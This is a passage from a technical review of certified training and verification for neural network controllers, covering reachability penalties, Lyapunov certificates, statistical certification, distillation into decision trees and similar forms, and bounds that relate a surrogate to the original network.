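After up to 20,000 iterations, the boxes for the neural controller missed both obstacles and reached the goal. An affine controller trained the same way avoided the obstacles in simulation, but its boxes hit one of them, so the fast verifier could not prove it safe.

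A second experiment isolates the penalty on volume. Chaudhury and colleagues trained one controller with a weight of 4 on this penalty and another with a weight of 0.05. The two behaved almost identically in simulation, but the computed boxes were much tighter for the controller with the larger weight. So at least on this task, training could remove much of the looseness without noticeably changing the vehicle's behavior.

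Another penalty discourages the boxes from moving once the vehicle is near its goal. With this penalty, on a different route, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22, which proves that the vehicle never leaves the earlier box. That box is about 5.5 units long and the goal region is one unit wide, so the vehicle provably stays near the goal but not necessarily at it.

The largest system they tried is a quadrotor model with six state variables, controlled by a network with hidden layers of 24, 48 and 24 units. After 3,000 iterations, the boxes avoided both obstacles for all 20 steps. The model is simpler than a real quadrotor because the controller commands acceleration in each direction, so the aircraft never has to tilt.

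Chaudhury and colleagues give a training time only for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable system. Training took 45 seconds, compared with 188 seconds for an earlier method that estimated the gradients numerically. They acknowledge that penalties are not hard constraints, so training can settle on a controller whose boxes overlap the corner of an obstacle because that brings them nearer the goal. The controller's safety is then unproven. One remedy they suggest is to train separate controllers for different parts of the starting set.

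### Adding the bounds to a distillation loss

The same kind of penalty can accompany imitation. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, record a nominal controller as it follows random commands, then train a network with two hidden layers of 64 units to reproduce its actions. For their quadrotor, which has twelve state variables and does tilt, the teacher is a PD controller, a PID controller without the integral term. The loss has three parts:

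- the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's actions;
- the squared difference between the states that follow from those actions;
- a multiple of log(1 + W), where W is the total width of the student's reachable boxes over all steps and variables.

The logarithm keeps a few very large boxes from dominating the training. If W rises from 10 to 10,000, the third part grows only from 2.4 to 9.2 before the multiplier is applied. Shen and Chou also start with a horizon of one step and lengthen it gradually, because the boxes of a half-trained network can grow so fast over many steps that the gradients become useless.

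Computing the loss involves running the student forward through a model of the plant, so the student reaches the states that its own errors produce. Unlike in DAgger, the label for those states is still the action that the teacher took in the original recording, so the second part of the loss has to teach the student how to return to the recorded path.

Their tool combines CROWN with the Taylor models described earlier for trees. It passes linear relationships between the state variables back and forth between controller and plant, whereas some earlier tools passed only ranges. On 1,000 random starting boxes for each task, the penalty made the reachable sets much smaller and tracking slightly worse. The other task was pushing a T-shaped object, and the analysis used a learned network as the plant.

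Long horizons remain difficult. For the quadrotor controller, the computed sets had a median volume 1.9 times that of the sampled ones at the usual horizon and 18.6 times at five times that horizon. These figures exclude the 42% of cases in which the computed set became infinite. Splitting the starting box into eight pieces reduced that share to 24% and the ratio at the longest horizon to 6.2.

Shen and Chou do not report training times, but their reachability analysis is fast. Computing 100 steps took 0.14 seconds for one quadrotor and 0.20 seconds for a swarm of six with 72 state variables. They did not train a controller on a system the size of the swarm.

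### Learning a controller and its Lyapunov function together

A Lyapunov function avoids long horizons altogether. For the cart-pole tree, Bastani and colleagues fixed the controller first and then computed V. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train both at once, so that each can adapt to the other. They write V either as a quadratic function or as

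V(s) = |φ(s) − φ(s\*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(s − s\*)‖₁,

where φ is a network, s\* is the target state, R is a trainable matrix and ε is a small positive number. Whatever the weights, V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. What remains is to make V fall by a fraction κ at every step, within the region where V is below a level ρ.

Let d(s) be the distance by which the next state F(s) lies outside the box under study. The violation at a state s is, up to a weighting factor,

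min( ρ − V(s), max(0, V(F(s)) − (1 − κ)·V(s)) + d(s) ).

This number is positive only if s is inside the region and either V does not decrease enough or the next state leaves the box. Training searches for violations by moving sampled states to increase it. The worst states are added to a growing list, and training then adjusts both functions to reduce the violations on that list. This is called counterexample-guided training. The search takes little compute but can miss violations, so α,β-CROWN checks the trained functions.

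Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, then certified the largest region V < ρ that fitted inside it. Yang and colleagues give an example where the box is a square from −1 to 1 in two variables and V is the squared distance from the centre. The old rule certifies a disc of area 3.14, and theirs certifies the whole square, of area 4. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, training succeeded only under the new rule. Under the old one, counterexamples kept appearing because the controller had to stabilise even the corners of the box, which may be impossible.

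They also trained controllers for systems whose whole state cannot be measured. A second network, the observer, estimates the state from the sensors, and its errors become extra state variables in the proof. For example, a quadrotor that measures its distance from the ground with a lidar has four state variables and four estimation errors, so the proof has eight dimensions.

### From single counterexamples to whole boxes

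Proving the lidar quadrotor stable took 8.9 hours, even after training had removed every counterexample it could find. Correcting individual points does not tighten the bounds between them, so Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train on boxes of states. The loss for each box is CROWN's upper bound on the violation anywhere inside it, plus a small term for the worst violation that a search can find.

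A single box covering the whole region would give a bound too loose to be useful, so training starts with tens of thousands of boxes. After each pass through the data, it halves every box it could not verify, trying each variable and cutting along the one that lowers the loss most. For the six-variable quadrotor, 46,336 boxes grew to 29 million. By the end, CROWN could verify 95.6% of them without further splitting, and α,β-CROWN verified the rest. Starting α,β-CROWN from the boxes left over from training saved a lot of time: for the lidar quadrotor, verification took 0.8 hours with them and had not finished after 12 hours without them.

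The table compares the two methods by the volume of the certified region and the time for the final proof:

| System | Variables in the proof | Region, counterexamples | Region, boxes | Proof time, counterexamples | Proof time, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 239 | 505 | 33 s | 1.8 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 39 s | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 6.3 | 12.2 | 94 s | 5.3 s |
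| Cart-pole | 4 | – | 1.35 | – | 2.7 s |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | – | 47 | – | 16 s |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 3.3 | 54 | 1.1 h | 49 s |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 h | 0.8 h |

For cart-pole, Shi and colleagues had only one earlier result to compare with, a region of 0.037, and theirs is 36 times as large. The lidar quadrotor's region grew 164-fold, which is equivalent to less than doubling its width in each of eight dimensions. It still fills only about 0.1% of the box under study, while the pendulum's region fills 88%.

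Longer training offsets some of the time saved on the proof. For the six-variable quadrotor, training rose from 8 minutes to 1.5 hours, so the whole process took longer than before. For the lidar version, it fell from 9 hours to 2.8 hours.

All these controllers are tiny. Yang and colleagues used two to four hidden layers of eight units each. When they used a Lyapunov network, its layers had 16, 16 and 8 units. Shi and colleagues kept essentially the same designs. They name the low dimension of the systems as the main limitation, which is unsurprising because the method covers the state space with boxes.

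An earlier group had reported a verified controller for the aircraft, but Yang and colleagues found a mistake in the code that selected which states to check. The code was meant to skip only a small area around the target, where the largest state variable is below 0.1. Instead, it skipped every state where the smallest variable is below 0.1, which left out much of the region it was meant to cover. The verifier's results were correct for the states it did check. With the error corrected, the earlier training method no longer produced a controller.

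### Where a teacher still helps

Verifier-guided training can start from random weights, as it did for the unicycle, but Li and colleagues say counterexample-guided training typically needs a specially designed starting point. A classical controller can provide one; Wei and colleagues used a linear quadratic regulator.

Yang and colleagues use the regulator to guide the shape of the region. They pick states at which the regulator's Lyapunov function has equal values, and training tries to bring those states into the region. Irregularly scattered states would pull the region in conflicting directions. Shi and colleagues instead sample states at random from the box and still certify larger regions, so the regulator is convenient here but not necessary.

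A teacher seems most useful as a source of labels when the controller must do more than settle at a point. It is hard to express "follow these commands the way the existing controller does" as a penalty on boxes, but easy to record that controller and imitate it, as Shen and Chou do. None of these papers reports using a large network trained by reinforcement learning as the teacher, so it is an open question how much of such a teacher's performance would remain under a penalty on the bounds.

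### A statistical guarantee instead

All these methods require equations for the plant and a modest number of variables. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, give up the proof over every state and need only a simulator. Their method has a similar loop to counterexample-guided training:

1. Choose some scenarios, each a starting state plus any disturbances during the run.
2. Search for network weights that are safe in all of them and maximise the lowest reward. The search adds random changes to the weights, tries each change and its opposite in simulation, and moves towards the better ones.
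3. Test the result on fresh random scenarios. If any fail, add them to the collection and return to step 2.

If a policy passes enough fresh scenarios in a row, the method certifies with at least 99% confidence that the chance of a random scenario violating the safety requirements or earning less than a stated reward is at most 1%. For a single fixed policy, 459 successes in a row would be enough, because a policy that fails more than 1% of the time has less than a 1% chance of such a run. Curcio and colleagues required well over 1,000 successes in a row.

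The approach works on much larger systems than any tool in the table above can handle. They certified a controller for Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, with a minimum reward of 12,240. They also ran the safety part of the test on 25 published controllers trained with standard methods for four simulated walkers, and 19 failed.

The certificate from Curcio and colleagues allows the Humanoid to fall in one run out of a hundred, and it holds only for scenarios drawn from the test distribution. This is a weaker guarantee than they claim when they call their policies "formally verified" and write that the Humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state. A Lyapunov proof covers every state in its region, including those that a random sample would almost never contain.

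### Controllers that are easy to bound because they do little

A penalty on loose bounds favours controllers that keep their reachable sets small, and the easiest way to do so may be to avoid acting. If the unicycle's loss penalised only collisions and volume, a controller could turn the vehicle to one fixed heading and park. It would never hit an obstacle, and its boxes could have zero volume after the first step because the heading would no longer vary. Only the loss terms for the goal discourage parking, since the vehicle would be about nine units from the goal at every step. If those terms have too little weight, training may produce a controller that moves the vehicle but stops it short of the goal.

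In Lyapunov training, the certified region can shrink even if the controller does not become more conservative. The condition applies only where V is below ρ, so making V large everywhere satisfies it almost trivially. If ρ stays at 1 and a quadratic V in six variables grows by a factor of 1,000, the certified volume falls by a factor of a billion. Shi and colleagues therefore add a penalty when too few random states lie inside the region. They set the desired share between 60% and 90% for the pendulum and path tracking, and at 10% for the harder systems. This share is the only setting they tune for each system.

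A controller with a large region can still be sluggish. The main measures in these comparisons, the region's volume and the proof time, don't reflect how quickly the system settles or how well it otherwise performs. The rate κ sets a minimum speed, but lowering it to make the proof easier also permits slower controllers. SMC-ES addresses excessive caution more directly by certifying a minimum reward along with safety. For example, a Humanoid that stood still would never fall, but its reward would be far below 12,240.

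## How much performance the simpler controller loses

Most results so far come from groups that each distilled their own teacher policies into one form of student. These results show that a particular tree or program worked, but not whether another form would have lost less performance. Testing that requires distilling the same teachers into several forms.

### Fifteen kinds of student from the same teachers

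Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, did this for 16 tasks. Eight were classic control problems such as cart-pole, four were simulated robots, and four were Atari games in which the controller receives the positions of objects instead of images. The teachers were neural networks from a public collection. The students came in 15 kinds:

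- linear policies;
- decision trees in five sizes, from 4 to 128 nodes;
- oblique trees in the same five sizes, whose questions can combine several variables;
- ReLU networks in four sizes, the largest with two layers of 16 units.

Training each kind of student policy repeatedly, using behaviour cloning, DAgger or Q-DAgger, produced about 40,000 students. About 35,000 were for classic control and only 400 for Atari, so the Atari results are much less certain.

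Students trained with DAgger almost always matched their teachers on classic control, but the average student did not match its teacher on the robots and the Atari games. That average includes trees with only four nodes, so it is a poor guide to how well the best student can do.

No form did best overall, though networks tended to do best on classic control tasks and trees on Atari games. Kohler and colleagues also picked the best student of each kind for each task and ran it for 100 new episodes. The best compromise between return and simplicity was a network for lunar lander, where a spacecraft has to touch down gently, and a tree for Pong. Some fairly simple students solved half-cheetah, but no student of any kind solved Seaquest, whose state has 180 variables.

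They measured a student's simplicity by the time it takes to compute an action and by its size in bytes. Optimised libraries hide most of the differences in both, so they first rewrote every student as plain Python that does one operation at a time. The two measures can rank students differently. For lunar lander, which has eight state variables and four actions, a network with two layers of 16 units needs 448 multiplications per decision. A balanced tree with 128 leaves runs only 7 tests per decision, but its code contains 127.

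### Losses task by task

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, give returns for trees with up to 1,024 leaves:

| Task | State variables | Actions | Teacher's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | 3 choices | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 |
| Mountain car, continuous | 2 | 1 number | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 1 number | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 |
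| Cart-pole | 4 | 2 choices | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 3 choices | −84 ± 25 | −86 ± 44 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 numbers | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 4 choices | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| Lunar lander, continuous | 8 | 2 numbers | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 6 numbers | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 numbers | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

The loss is close to zero for mountain car, acrobot, swimmer and cart-pole. Other groups have found the same for cart-pole and mountain car, and for Pong when the student receives object positions. Pendulum and lunar lander probably fall in the middle, but their returns vary too much between episodes to be sure. The trees lost about half of the teacher's return on the two running robots.

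The loss also depends on how good the teacher was. On half-cheetah, Bastani and colleagues' tree lost only 4% relative to its teacher, which scored 4,189. Ringer and Tokic's tree lost 44% but still scored higher than that teacher, although the two groups may have used different simulator versions. On lunar lander, a teacher that scores 149 is easy to beat because the usual threshold for solving the task is 200.

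Piecewise-affine students show a similar pattern. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) places points in the state space, each with its own affine law that applies wherever that point is the nearest. The method adds points where the teacher's critic gives the student's actions the lowest values. The return fell only from 93.7 to 90.8 on continuous mountain car with about 6 laws, and it fell from 162 to 155 on lunar lander with about 56. On BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot with 24 state variables, it fell from 313 to 226 with about 117 laws. A variant that placed its points at random used about 364 laws and scored only 195.

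### Is the form or the training method to blame?

A small tree may perform badly because no tree of that size performs well, or because the training method missed a better one. Vos and Verwer's method, OMDT, can distinguish these cases on small problems because it searches for the best possible tree of a given size. It uses no teacher, but it requires a finite list of states with known rewards and transition probabilities.

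Let x(s, a) be how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by a factor γ. OMDT maximises the total reward, Σ x(s, a)·r(s, a), where r is the expected reward for one step. For every state s, the frequencies have to satisfy

Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ·Σ P(s | s′, a)·x(s′, a),

where the last sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a, p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P is the probability of moving from s′ to s. In other words, the policy leaves each state as often as it enters it. Yes-or-no variables describe which threshold each node tests and which action each leaf takes, and x(s, a) has to be zero unless the tree chooses a in s. As the solver runs, it finds better trees and also lowers an upper bound on what any tree could achieve. When the two meet, the tree is provably the best of its size.

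Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 problems, using trees with at most seven questions. VIPER imitated a perfect teacher, so a weak teacher cannot explain its losses. On seven problems, the solver proved its tree optimal within two hours. In this table, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy of any size scores 1:

| Problem | VIPER's tree | Best tree | Lost to the size limit | Lost to the method |
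|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 3D navigation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Inventory management | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic lights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Frozen lake, 8×8 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Frozen lake, 4×4 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| XOR | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.66 |

VIPER's losses add up to 1.18, of which only 0.09 was unavoidable at this size.

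The method fails for different reasons on different problems. On XOR, it fails because CART grows the tree greedily. The right action is the same in diagonally opposite quarters of a square, so any single cut through the middle leaves both sides evenly mixed. Such a cut doesn't improve CART's splitting score, even though three splits would be enough to copy the teacher exactly.

In frozen lake, an agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into holes, and the perfect policy is too complicated for a decision tree with eight leaves. On a 12×12 map, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and OMDT's scored 0.68, where the perfect policy scores 1. VIPER used some of its leaves on the right-hand side of the map, where the teacher often goes but the student does not, and had too few left to avoid the holes on the other side. OMDT had not proved its tree optimal, so a better eight-leaf tree may exist. VIPER's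 method therefore accounts for at least 0.49 of its loss, and the size limit for at most 0.32.

OMDT did worse than VIPER on tic-tac-toe, the largest problem at 2,424 states, where it had reached only 0.43 after two hours while VIPER scored 0.80. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) breaks the optimisation into smaller steps and handles up to 7,958 states. Starting from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it beat an hour of OMDT on five of nine problems and did worse on three. By comparison, even a coarse grid for cart-pole, with 100 values per variable, would have 100 million states.

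Nobody can yet use this approach to work out how much of the loss on half-cheetah is avoidable. Training a tree directly by gradient descent is more practical for continuous tasks. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that trees trained this way, which averaged about 50 nodes, achieved much higher rewards on several control tasks than trees learned by other methods.

One can also fix the acceptable loss and minimise the controller's size. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for a small tree whose value is within ε of the optimum, and confirms this with a model checker. In one example, a robot crosses a hillside where each move has a 10% chance of sliding it south. An exact copy of the optimal controller needs 33 nodes. Ignoring states that the controller never reaches, along with similar savings, cuts this to 21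 at no loss, and setting ε to 0.001 cuts it to five.

### What a mixture of trees buys

A more complex form can reduce the loss in performance, but it may also be harder to verify. *MoËT* (Vasić, Petrović and colleagues, 2022) combines several decision trees, called experts. Each expert has a linear formula that scores the current state, and in the verified version, the expert with the highest score alone chooses the action. The borders between experts can therefore run at any angle, unlike those between a tree's leaves.

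In one example, the best move on a square grid is left below the diagonal and right above it. VIPER needs 9 nodes to copy this policy on a 5×5 grid and 21 on a 10×10 grid. A mixture needs only two experts for a grid of any size, and each expert always picks the same move, so it has no decision nodes.

On cart-pole, the best mixture reduced to a single rule, which pushes right if 2.18x + 7.22v + 20.64θ + 25.33ω > −1 and left otherwise. It agreed with its teacher 99.8% of the time, compared with about 97% for the best VIPER tree. Both achieved the maximum return of 200, so the extra fidelity did not improve performance.

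On lunar lander, the best mixture scored 262, compared with about 215 for the best VIPER tree and 191 for the teacher. That mixture agreed with its teacher 55% of the time. The mixture that agreed most often, at 79%, scored 204.

Vasić and colleagues measured proof effort by using Z3 to check the ten-step safety property for cart-pole. This took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two experts and up to 336 seconds with eight. The number of experts affected the time more than their depth did. But one linear rule is enough for cart-pole. They verified nothing for lunar lander, where the richer form did raise the return, so it is unknown how much more proof effort that improvement would require.

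### What makes a policy hard to simplify

The number of state variables is the most obvious possible reason why some tasks lose more performance than others, but the evidence for this is weak. Kohler and colleagues fitted a model that predicts how complex the good students are from the properties of each task. The number of state variables accounted for 81% of the model's predictive importance for computing time and 36% for size, while the number of actions accounted for only 1% to 2%. However, there were only 16 tasks, and a linear policy with more inputs takes longer to compute whether or not the inputs are useful. A small tree can also play this version of Pong, which has 20 state variables, probably because most decisions depend on just a few of them.

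Trees with fixed actions have particular trouble with tasks that need several continuous actions at once. Half-cheetah has six motors, so even four torque levels per motor would give 4,096 combinations, four times the number of leaves in Ringer and Tokic's trees. Affine laws avoid this limit, but Deproost and colleagues still lost 28% on BipedalWalker. They trained only on recordings of the teacher, so some of that loss may come from cloning rather than from the controller's form.

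A long list of discrete actions causes a different problem: some actions may be interchangeable, and plain cloning penalises a student for choosing an equivalent one. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) built a pole-balancing task with 100 actions in which most forces appear about four times. They added a term that rewards actions with a high advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), and their linear students then scored higher on average and varied less. On mountain car with 50 actions, cloning alone was good enough.

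Some policies depend on the past. A robot that has to collect a parcel and then deliver it may need to turn left at a junction before the pickup and right afterwards. A decision tree that sees only the robot's position cannot do this, however large it is. Kinská and colleagues' tool supports controllers with memory for such goals. In the classic control and robot tasks above, the measurements already include velocities, so the results provide little evidence of how much performance a student loses when its teacher relies on memory.

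Well-chosen inputs can make up for a simple form. In the grid example, an ordinary tree would need only one question if x + y were an input. Dispoto and colleagues distilled a trading policy into a linear one that compares how much of an asset traders want to buy and to sell at the best prices. This worked because both quantities were already inputs and the task had no transaction costs.

### Problems with the measurements

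A mean return can hide rare failures. Ringer and Tokic's cart-pole tree averaged 488 out of 500, which looks like a loss of 2%. If the spread of 59 is a standard deviation, the figures would fit a controller that scores 500 in 96% of episodes and drops the pole around step 200 in the other 4%. A guaranteed bound on the average can hide rare failures too. If the optimal controller fails in 0.01% of runs, a tree within ε = 0.001 of it may fail in 0.11%, which is eleven times as often.

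Researchers often train many students and report the best, which favours lucky ones. Vasić and colleagues checked for this by running their selected students again. These are the results for pendulum, where the teacher scored −158:

| Mixture | Return when selected | Return when run again |
|---|---|---|
| 2 experts, depth 12 | −120 | −177 |
| 6 experts, depth 13 | −127 | −147 |
| 4 experts, depth 15 | −134 | −166 |
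| 7 experts, depth 17 | −141 | −170 |
| 8 experts, depth 16 | −170 | −130 |

On the second run, the best and worst of the five students swapped places, even though each score is an average over 100 episodes. Four students seemed to beat the teacher on the first run, but only two did on the second. On lunar lander, the average return of the ten selected mixtures fell from 231 to 211.

Many benchmarks are too easy to separate good methods from bad ones. Almost every form of student gets a perfect or nearly perfect score on cart-pole. When Kinská and colleagues allowed a loss of 0.01, their tool produced single-node trees for nearly half of their benchmarks. Relative gains can also mislead when scores are close to zero. Xiong and colleagues report a 506% improvement on one problem, where the normalised return rose from 0.0005 to 0.0029.

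The measured loss also depends on the threshold for success. Kohler and colleagues count half-cheetah as solved at 3,000, about a third of what Ringer and Tokic's teacher scored. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they lowered the usual threshold from 3,800 to 2,000 because one of the public teachers reached only 2,200. A good return on the training task also doesn't show how well a student performs in new situations, and how well programs do so is still disputed.

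Simplicity is no easier to measure than performance. Ringer and Tokic count leaves, but acknowledge that a larger tree with meaningful questions may be easier to read than a smaller one. Neither they nor Kohler and colleagues tested their measures on people. For verification, proof time matters more. Kohler and colleagues measured it for networks using random queries about single decisions, and found that it rose steeply with network size. They left out trees because those need a different solver, so the times would not be comparable. Their comparison across forms therefore covers return, computing time and size, but not how hard it is to prove anything about the closed loop.

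## Whether a proof about the student holds for the original network

If every simple student loses too much performance, an engineer can keep the original network in control and analyse a student as a surrogate. A proof about the student then needs a limit on how far the network's behaviour can differ from the student's, because one can be safe when the other is not, as in toy Pong and on the TurtleBot.

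### What 97.9% agreement is worth

The usual measure of similarity is fidelity, the share of states on which the student and the original network agree. Farooq measured it for teams of simulated drones that search a 20-by-20 grid for three targets and send each other coded messages. Farooq distilled each drone's network into a decision tree with about 1,800 questions, and the trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of 20,000 states held back from training. Farooq then translated the trees for PRISM, a model checker that computes the probability of events in systems that involve chance. For five drones, PRISM calculated a 0.3% risk of a collision during a 200-step episode, below the limit of 1%.

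As in the analysis of behaviour cloning, the chance that a tree ever leaves its network's path is at most H·ε, where H is the number of steps and ε the disagreement rate. Only those runs can end differently, so

network's risk ≤ tree's risk + H·ε.

Here H·ε is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative, as Farooq acknowledges. For the bound to add at most one percentage point of risk, H·ε must be at most 0.01, which requires at least 99.995% agreement, or at most one disagreement in 20,000 decisions. That is enough for one controller, but any of the five drones could be the first to deviate, so each would need 99.999% agreement.

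Larger trees are unlikely to reach 99.995% agreement. When Farooq grew the trees from about 1,800 questions to 4,200, agreement rose only from 97.9% to 98.3%. Better inputs helped far more, since trees given only the drones' raw observations agreed 78.2% of the time. It would also be hard to confirm 99.995% agreement by sampling. Doing so with 95% confidence would require about 60,000 independent states with no disagreements, three times the size of Farooq's test set.

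### Checking the networks by simulation

Because the bound is empty, Farooq ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and compared the results with PRISM's figures for the trees:

| Property | Trees, from PRISM | Networks, simulated | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% | ±0.09 |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% | ±0.26 |
| All drones keep their distance | 97.2% | 97.8% | ±0.29 |
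| The team captures a target | 97.8% | 98.4% | ±0.25 |
| The team captures all targets | 43.8% | 48.2% | ±0.98 |
| Drones coordinate a capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | ±0.68 |

The differences for the safety properties (the first three rows) are all larger than their margins of error, though only slightly for collisions. Farooq writes that they are all within the margins, which is incorrect. The networks therefore behave measurably differently from the model of the trees. They did better on all six properties, so the trees' figures are cautious here, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

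The simulation is also better evidence about the networks than the trees are. It recorded 20 collisions in 10,000 episodes, a rate of 0.2%, and the margin of error puts the networks' risk below 0.3% without any need for a tree or a model checker. The trees could still be useful for other questions, and Farooq points out that PRISM can repeat the analysis for different starting positions without distilling the networks again. But the 97.9% agreement was measured in episodes with uniformly random starts, and it could be worse if the drones start in a cluster.

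Farooq attributes the close match on safety to where the disagreements occur. Only 7% of the disagreements are in states where another drone is within two cells, while 68% are in crowded areas with at least three drones in message range. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't give a bound, because a different move in open space can still cause a collision many steps later.

Even the 0.3% applies to an approximate model of the trees and the drones around them. The joint behaviour of all the drones is too complex for PRISM, so Farooq analyses them in pairs and adds up the pairs' risks, which is sound because every collision involves at least one pair. But the analysis replaces the surrounding drones with random processes, estimated from 1,000 simulated runs, and makes each tree take an occasional random action to represent its imperfect leaves. Farooq does not claim that these estimates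 are conservative.

With seven drones there are 21 pairs, and their risks add up to 0.41%. In Farooq's worst case, the estimate for each pair is off by 0.08 percentage points, which adds 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 points and brings the total to 2.09%. This exceeds the 1% limit, although Farooq writes that the total remains well below it. The worst case may be too pessimistic, because the figure of 0.08 comes from a test in which halving the data for the random processes shifted the collision risk of the whole team, not of one pair, by that amount. If 0.08 is the error in the total, the risk is about 0.5%. However, the shift in a single test is not an upper bound on the error for a pair or for the team. Farooq suggests replacing the estimated probabilities with confidence intervals, and expects this to raise the verified risk for five drones from 0.3% to about 0.8%.

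### Bounding the difference at every state

Fidelity describes only the sampled states, and it treats a slightly different action the same as an opposite one. If actions are continuous, a more useful number is the largest difference between the two outputs at any state in a region:

ρ = max |network(s) − student(s)|.

Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network*, compute a bound on ρ by merging the two networks into one:

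1. Put the networks side by side and feed them the same input, with no connections between them.
2. If the student has fewer layers, add layers that pass its values on unchanged.
3. Add a final layer that subtracts the student's output from the original network's.
4. Use an existing verification tool to bound the output of the merged network.

In the merged network, a verification tool can use the fact that both outputs depend on the same input. Bounds computed separately for each network don't use this fact, so they could not show that even two identical networks agree.

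Xiang and Shao tested this on 27 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. For each network, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, they trained a student with two layers of 10 neurons. The property concerns a single decision, so the test involves no plant. They enlarged the set of unsafe outputs by ρ and checked whether the student avoids the enlarged set. If it does, the original network is safe.

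This settled 18 of the 27 cases. In the other nine, the original network was safe in six and unsafe in three. The method succeeded for every safe network with ρ below 0.026 and failed for every one with ρ above 0.036.

In Xiang and Shao's experiments, using the students saves at most 19% of the total verification time, though they conclude that the reduction is significant. Checking all 27 original networks directly took 2,238 seconds. The nine unsettled cases, which still need a direct check, account for 1,792 of those seconds and include the five slowest networks. Checking the students took another 13 seconds. The 19% leaves out the time needed to compute ρ, which the paper does not report.

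A smaller ρ would settle more cases, and training can target it directly. In *Approximate Bisimulation Relation Restoration for Neural Networks Based On Knowledge Distillation*, Chen, Mo and colleagues (2024) look for inputs where the two networks' outputs differ most, correct the student's targets there and retrain it. Unlike DAgger, which adds the states the student visits, this method adds the states where the student imitates worst. On a small random network with two inputs, it reduced the guaranteed bound on the difference from 0.107 to 0.069.

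### Merging neurons instead of training a student

The word "bisimulation" in these titles comes from the theory of computation, where two systems are bisimilar if each can match every step of the other. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) applies this idea to individual neurons and builds the smaller network by merging neurons in the original, with no training. The method can merge two neurons in a layer if they have the same activation function and bias, and receive the same total weight from each group of merged neurons in the previous layer.

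For example, suppose two neurons have already merged. One neuron in the next layer receives weights of 1 and 3 from them, and another receives 2 and 2. Both totals are 4, so the two neurons in the next layer can also merge, provided their other inputs match. The merged neuron's outgoing weights are the sums of the old ones. The reduced network computes the same function as the original, so any proof about the reduced network also holds for the original. Prabhakar also gives an algorithm that finds the smallest network obtainable this way.

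The difficulty is that the weights in many networks rarely match exactly. Prabhakar therefore lets the totals and biases differ by up to δ, which allows more merging but changes the output. For a ReLU network with k layers of weights, the change is at most

b·((2a)ᵏ − 1) / (2a − 1),

where a is the number of neurons in the widest layer times the largest weight, and b is proportional to δ. (The paper prints (2/a)ᵏ, but its derivation gives (2a)ᵏ.) A network the size of those in ACAS Xu has k = 7. If its largest weight were 0.5, a would be 25 and the bound would be about 16 billion times b. The bound takes very little computing, but it is far too loose at that depth. Prabhakar reports no experiments, so it is unclear how much a real controller would shrink before the bound became useless.

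### From outputs to trajectories

A bound on ρ is still an open-loop result, and the effect of a small difference depends on the plant. Suppose the plant's next state is 1.1x + u and the network's output is always within 0.05 of the student's.

If the student is u = −0.3x, its closed loop multiplies x by 0.8 at every step. The network's loop does the same and adds an error of at most 0.05. If both start in the same state and their trajectories are g apart at one step, they are at most 0.8g + 0.05 apart at the next, so the gap never exceeds 0.05 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.25. A proof that the student always stays more than 0.25 away from every unsafe state therefore also proves that the network never reaches one.

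If the student is u = −0.05x, its loop multiplies x by 1.05, and a gap of g can grow to 1.05g + 0.05 in one step. After 50 steps the bound on the gap is 10.5. Under the student, a state that starts within 0.01 of zero stays within 0.12 for all 50 steps. A safety proof for the student could be easy, but it would need a margin of 10.5 to cover the network.

The output difference is 0.05 in both cases. An engineer can't avoid the second case by picking a more stable student, because the student has to stay close to the network. Instead, the network's own closed loop has to suppress errors.

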